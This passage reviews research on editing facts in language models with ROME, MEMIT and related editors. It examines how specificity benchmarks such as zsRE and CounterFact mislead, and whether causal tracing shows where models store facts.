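These scores distinguish editors that zsRE could not. On GPT-2 XL, FT and ROME are one point apart on zsRE specificity and 35 points apart here. KE has the highest zsRE specificity in the ROME paper but the lowest neighborhood score in the GPT-2 XL column. A sample of generated text illustrates the low scores. After the researchers inserted the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the KE and MEND models also said that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in medicine. The ROME model still said Millikan worked in astronomy, as the unedited model had.

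This problem got worse when Meng and colleagues trained KE and MEND on CounterFact. Paraphrase scores on GPT-2 XL rose above 95%, but neighborhood scores fell to 6.9% for KE and 5.5% for MEND. Both editors had apparently learned to make the model give the new answer for almost any similar subject. KE-zsRE and MEND-zsRE may have the same fault. Their paraphrase scores are also high, and although their zsRE specificity looks normal, the zsRE questions would be unlikely to reveal the fault.

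A high neighborhood score can also mean that the editor did very little. After 10,000 edits, MEND scores 83.0% because it leaves GPT-J almost unchanged, and its efficacy is 15.7%, barely above the unedited model's 15.2%. For single edits on GPT-J, FT+L's neighborhood score is close to ROME's, but its paraphrase score is only 47.9%, compared with 99.1% for ROME.

Complete collapse is harder to recognize on CounterFact than on zsRE, because a model that chooses at random between CounterFact's two answers scores 50%. Repeated ROME scores almost exactly 50% on efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood. FT-W's neighborhood score of 46.9% is slightly below chance, so its model assigns a higher probability to the inserted falsehood than to the true answer for more than half of the neighbors.

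After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the neighborhood score falls by almost ten points, while zsRE specificity falls by 0.4 points. Part of the difference may come from the type of edit, since zsRE edits insert true facts and the others insert false ones. But the main reason is probably that edits are more likely to affect the neighbors than the facts zsRE checks.

CounterFact's neighborhood prompts still don't test other facts about the edited subject. Meng and colleagues found damage to such facts by reading generated text, and they call it essence drift. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

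### Reference answers that the model never knew

A specificity test can only show that a model kept its knowledge if the model had that knowledge before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this by giving an unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 2,000 of the unrelated zsRE questions. GPT-5-nano judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer, and they then scored the questions where it agreed separately from those where it did not.

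| Unedited model's response | Share of questions | Accuracy per token | Whole answer matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with the reference | 33% | 40.6 | 0.5 |
| Disagrees with the reference | 67% | 37.6 | 0.0 |

The model's accuracy per token is only three points higher on the questions it can answer than on those it can't, so most of the score must come from something other than knowing the fact. Liu and colleagues attribute it to teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier tokens of the reference answer and can make the later ones easy to guess whatever the question was. The match for whole answers is near zero because a chat model tends to reply in full sentences and so seldom begins with the exact reference text, even when it knows the answer.

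The same researchers found that unedited GPT-2 XL had no whole-answer matches but a per-token accuracy of 24.9%. That is close to the ROME paper's specificity score of 24.2%, which suggests that nearly all of that score was credit for partly correct answers.

Next, they tested whether the score responds when an editor does more damage. They inserted 2,000 zsRE facts in one batch with MEMIT and varied λ, the setting that gives weight to a layer's old associations. Lower values allow larger side effects. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

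| λ | Accuracy per token | Top prediction unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 24.9 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 25.3 | 99.4 |
| 150,000 | 26.2 | 90.0 |
| 15,000 | 26.5 | 70.6 |
| 1,500 | 25.7 | 66.6 |
| 150 | 23.8 | 56.5 |

The last column is the percentage of unrelated questions after which the model's most probable next token is the same as before editing. At the usual λ of 15,000, editing changes that token for 29% of the questions, yet accuracy rises. Accuracy rises more on Llama 3, from 38.5% to 43.4%, and the share of whole answers that Llama 3 matches rises from 0.2% to 5.2%. One plausible explanation is that inserting thousands of short answers teaches the model to answer questions briefly, making its output more like the reference answers.

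Researchers still use the old score. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a zsRE specificity of 41.6% for their unedited model and higher scores for five of the eight editors they test. No editor could beat the unedited model if the score measured how well the model's other answers are preserved, but their table marks the highest score, 49.9%, as the best result.

Liu and colleagues also consider CounterFact's comparison too easy to pass. It only detects cases where the inserted answer becomes more likely than the true one, so a model can shift toward a third answer without losing credit. Unedited Llama 3 passes 81.2% of the comparisons even on facts where its own response doesn't match the reference. The wording of the two answers can also decide the outcome, because a model may assign one phrase a higher probability regardless of the question. These are fair objections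 to the neighborhood score as a general measure of damage, but they matter less for its original purpose of testing whether an inserted answer spreads to similar subjects. The 35-point gap between FT and ROME shows that the score can detect such spread.

### Comparing the edited model with the original

Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answers and comparing the model with itself. They take its probabilities for the next token after an unrelated question, before and after editing, and measure the difference in two ways. One is the KL divergence between the two distributions. The other is the overlap between the k most probable tokens:

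Overlap = |A ∩ B| / k,

where A is the set of the k most probable tokens before the edit and B is the set after it. If four of the original top five tokens are still in the top five, the overlap is 80%. For k = 1, this is the percentage in the last column above. An unedited model always scores 100%.

The new measure can reverse the ranking of two editors. On Llama 3, after 2,000 zsRE edits, an editor called AdaEdit has higher per-token accuracy than MEMIT on the unrelated questions (48.0% against 43.3%), but it preserves the top prediction for only 13.8% of them, against 46.0% for MEMIT. Another editor, RLEdit, scores only two points below the unedited model on accuracy but preserves only 1.65% of top predictions. The new measures also rank ten editors much more consistently across zsRE and CounterFact than the old ones.

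These percentages probably overstate how much knowledge the model loses. They depend only on the first token of the response, so a model that switches from "The strike ended" to "16 August" counts as changed, even if both answers give the same date. If editing does teach models to answer more briefly, this will happen often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores alternative valid continuations. Their main evidence for it is also somewhat circular, because they show that it tracks the strength of a penalty on changes inside the model, which a measure of changed output should do almost by design.

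In *SUIT*, a paper on an editor of the same name, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) compare more of the response. They first tried to keep only the zsRE records whose reference answers the unedited model could generate. For Llama 3, this left 144 of 19,086 records, largely because its responses tend to open with words like "the" or "he". They therefore used the unedited model's response as the reference, and counted an answer as preserved only if its first few tokens were the same after editing.

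Under this rule, MEMIT looks much more harmful than in its own paper. Park and colleagues inserted 1,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J in ten successive batches of 100. MEMIT's efficacy was 96.8%, almost the same as in the original test, but its specificity depended heavily on how many tokens had to match.

| Editor | First token | First two | First three | First four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 77.9 | 77.7 | 30.8 | 23.2 |
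| AlphaEdit | 94.4 | 94.1 | 50.5 | 41.6 |
| SUIT | 99.3 | 99.1 | 70.4 | 61.6 |

The sharp drop at the third token suggests that GPT-J begins many of its responses with the same two tokens, so agreement on those means little. Some of MEMIT's losses may also come from editing in successive batches, which the original test did not do. Exact matching counts "It ended in 1975" and "The strike ended in 1975" as different answers, but it counts two responses that begin "The strike ended in" as the same even if they then give different years.

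## Do the scores show where a model stores facts?

Meng and colleagues present ROME's results as evidence about how GPT-style models work. Their argument has four steps:

1. Causal tracing shows that MLP layers in the middle of the network have a decisive role in recalling a fact, at the last token of the subject's name.
2. If those layers store the fact, rewriting their weights should insert a new fact that survives rewording and spares other facts.
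3. ROME rewrites the weights of one such layer, with exactly that result.
4. Therefore the middle MLP layers store facts.

The argument involves three claims about a layer: that it takes part in recalling a fact, that it stores the fact, and that it is a good place to edit the fact. Each can be true without the others. An attention layer that copies "Seattle" from one token to another takes part in recall but may not store anything about Seattle. A layer that stores nothing about the Space Needle may still be a good place to insert a false location for it, if later layers use what an editing method writes there.

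### What causal tracing measures

Tracing compares three runs of the model on the same prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so the model loses track of the subject and gives "Seattle" a much lower probability. In the third run, they corrupt the subject again but reset one hidden state to its clean value, and let the rest of the computation continue. The effect of that state is

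P(o | corrupted subject, one state restored) − P(o | corrupted subject),

where o is the correct answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. The researchers then restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs to compare the two. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. The MLP result therefore applies to a group of layers rather than a single layer.

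A restored hidden state contains everything that earlier layers have added to it, including the subject's identity. A large effect might only mean that later layers can use that identity to retrieve the fact. To check this, Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring states then no longer helped in the lowest layers but still helped in higher ones. Freezing attention produced no such pattern. This is good evidence that the middle MLPs take part in recall. Meng and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-J with 501 facts, and chose layers 3 to 8 for MEMIT because freezing the MLPs made the most difference there.

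It is hard to treat the tracing peak as the place where a fact is stored. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last one. The peak can also move when the wording changes. In a few examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring and editing models, the peak for the Eiffel Tower's location was at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt. *Moir* (2026), a paper on a newer editor, reports that the average peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, though the tuning probably did not move the stored facts that far.

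### From a successful edit to a stored fact

Step 4 does not follow by logic alone, because an edit might also succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(success | the layer stores the fact) / P(success | the layer does not store it).

If edits succeed almost everywhere, this ratio is close to 1 and a success is hardly any evidence of location.

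An editor can score high on zsRE without changing the middle layers. FT changes layer 1 and MEND-zsRE changes several of the last layers, but both score within half a point of ROME on efficacy, and MEND-zsRE beats it on paraphrase. These editors work differently from ROME, so their scores don't show that ROME would do equally well in those layers.

zsRE has a second weakness as evidence about storage. Unedited GPT-2 XL gets few of the answers right, so for most records there was probably no stored fact to find. A successful edit shows that the layer can hold a new association, but not that training had put such associations there. CounterFact is better in this respect, since the unedited model usually prefers the true answer to the false one.

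Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same kind of inference on a different behavior, truthfulness. They started from an existing method that selects 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, and shifts their outputs to make answers more truthful. The method's simple edits worked far better on the selected heads than on random ones. They then used gradient-based training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads did as well as the selected ones, and for 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads, training that head alone worked about as well as training the whole set.

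Truthfulness is a broad tendency rather than a single fact, so this result doesn't carry over directly to ROME. But ROME also uses gradient descent to find the value it writes. Its success may therefore come as much from the power of that search as from what the layer stored before.

### Does editing elsewhere work worse?

The storage argument would be stronger if the same editor failed elsewhere in the model. Meng and colleagues tested this by running ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best to other wordings at layer 18, near the layer where causal tracing found the largest MLP effect. Edits at other tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this sweep, but it was almost certainly CounterFact, which is introduced just before the sweep.

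The researchers also fine-tuned the attention weights in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, with a limit on how far each weight could move. The edited model completed the original prompt correctly, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described the tower as a symbol of France. The model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome. This comparison changes the editing method as well as the location. FT+L, which puts the same kind of limit on an MLP layer, also generalizes poorly, so the limit could explain much of the failure.

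For MEMIT, Meng and colleagues compared five sets of MLP layers in GPT-J, four in the region that tracing had identified and one near the end of the network. Edits to the late layers did considerably worse, as did edits to attention. These tests, too, probably used CounterFact, because they included a fluency measure that the zsRE test lacks.

An edit in a late layer may fail for a reason unrelated to where the fact is stored. Meng and colleagues propose that attention in the upper layers carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt. If so, an edit at the subject's last token has to come before the layers where this happens. An edit in any earlier layer might work, whether or not that layer stored the original fact.

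The best layer also depends on the editor. The ROME paper used a small CounterFact sample to choose the layer for plain fine-tuning, and selected layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J. Both are well outside the ranges that tracing favored. If the place where a model stores facts determined where edits work best, fine-tuning the same kind of matrix should have favored the same layers as ROME.

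None of these comparisons used zsRE, but a later one did. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited three models with R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME. They compared the average result for three randomly chosen layers with the result for a layer that their own method selected. The zsRE scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Efficacy, random layers | Efficacy, selected layer | Paraphrase, random layers | Paraphrase, selected layer |
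| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4 | 98.5 | 59.2 | 81.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8 | 96.3 | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0 | 95.4 | 76.9 | 88.0 |

The choice of layer affects zsRE scores when the editor stays the same, and in GPT-2 XL it affects paraphrase most. But three random layers are a small sample, and the comparison tests where to edit rather than where the model stored the facts.

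### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

The ROME paper reports that, on average, tracing effects and editing performance are both high in the middle layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether editing also works best where tracing effects are high for individual facts. If so, and tracing finds one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better for the first fact.

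They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect across the MLP layers, restoring five layers at a time. They then edited the fact separately at nine layers between the first and the last, and measured success as

(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is the probability of the new false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as possible.

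For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers that MEMIT edits, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME still worked, with average edit success of 99% at its default layer and above 96% at every other layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last. At the default layer, which they number 6 because they count from one, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

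They also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor could explain, in percent:

| Editor | Choice of layer | Tracing effect | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6 | 6.2 | 75.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning, five layers | 77.5 | 5.5 | 77.7 |
| ROME | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 67.7 | 2.4 | 67.8 |

Once the layer is known, tracing adds at most 0.2 points. The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variation for ROME, but ROME succeeds at almost every layer except the last. Most of the variation is presumably between that layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. Paraphrase scores are a fairer test because they vary more within each layer. The choice of layer explains 27.9% of the variation in ROME's paraphrase scores, and adding tracing raises this to 30.3%. That gain is small, and it doesn't mean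 that stronger tracing effects go with better edits. At most layers, the relationship between tracing effects and ROME's average over efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores was slightly negative.

Hase and colleagues repeated the ROME test on zsRE with GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 79.5% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect explained 4.2%. For the average of the three scores, the figures were 65.4% and 5.9%. A high zsRE score for a fact is therefore very weak evidence that tracing had located that fact in the edited layer.

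The researchers looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because other facts might be so spread out that every edit hits part of them. Tracing still added only 0.2 points. They also made the editing task more like tracing, for example by erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the closest match, they trained the model to give the true answer when noise hides the subject, and tracing still added no more than 3.2 points.

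The ROME paper already offers a partial answer to Hase and colleagues, since it conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, edits could succeed throughout the middle range without matching each fact's tracing peak. But this weakens step 4 of the argument, because if any middle layer can accept any fact, a successful edit at layer 18 is not evidence that layer 18 held the original. The conjecture also doesn't explain why ROME can insert answers at layers outside the middle.

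### How an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere

Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Suppose several middle layers give "Paris" a lead of 3 over "Rome" in the model's final scores. An edit in an earlier layer that shifts the difference by 5 toward "Rome" puts "Rome" ahead by 2, even if the middle layers still contribute their lead of 3 for "Paris". ROME searches for a value based on its effect after the rest of the model has run, so it can find one large enough to do this without any information about which layers produced "Paris".

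Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, reach a similar conclusion from the algebra of ROME. They show that an edit adds a new value that counters the old ones without replacing them. To succeed, the new value must cancel the old answer's lead and give the new answer the desired lead. Their derivation simplifies a real model by assuming that only one attention layer separates the edited layer from the output.

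Their experiments also suggest that ROME's edits are tied to a particular name. In Llama 2, rephrasing a subject lowered its key's similarity to the original key from 1 to below 0.4. An edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica can therefore fail when the prompt refers to the "Republic of Slovenia". If the edit had replaced a single stored fact about the country, it should have worked under both names. The zsRE paraphrase score mostly misses this problem because its rewordings tend to keep the subject's name, as the Panzer 58 question does.

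Hase and colleagues also suggest that edits override information from other layers, but they find it surprising that editing works at so many layers, since each layer depends on the right input from those before it. They cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Zhao and colleagues as showing that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, whereas the ROME paper cites the same study as showing that changing the order of layers makes little difference.

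### Does tracing help to choose a layer?

Tracing may still be a useful guide to where to edit, even if it doesn't locate individual facts. Many researchers use it this way, and *Moir* relies on it to choose MEMIT's layers in six models. Datta and colleagues found that tracing does better than choosing layers at random, but that their own method usually does better than tracing. Their method measures how closely the gradients for the old and new answers align at each layer, and selects the layer with the highest total over a sample of edits. On GPT-2 XL, it gave better overall results than tracing in 11 of 12 combinations of editor and dataset, though the average improvement was only about 2%. On WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, the layer chosen by tracing reached 68.9% efficacy, well below the best single layer's 82.6%.

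In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing again pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and MEMIT worked best in roughly the same region. The two ranges did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring editing performance directly. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides mild support for tracing with a different kind of editor. Layers chosen by tracing did better than the last three layers on four of five measures, but most of the differences were under half a point.

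Whether a layer is good to edit seems to depend much more on the model than on the fact. Datta and colleagues searched for the best layer for each zsRE fact, then for the single layer that worked best across all of them. On GPT-2 XL, the single layer had an efficacy of 99.9%, against 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The gap was 0.2 points on LLaMA2-7B and 2.3 on Gemma3-12B. The best layers were similar across datasets but lay in different parts of the network in different models. However, the layer where tracing peaks varies widely from fact to fact within GPT-J.
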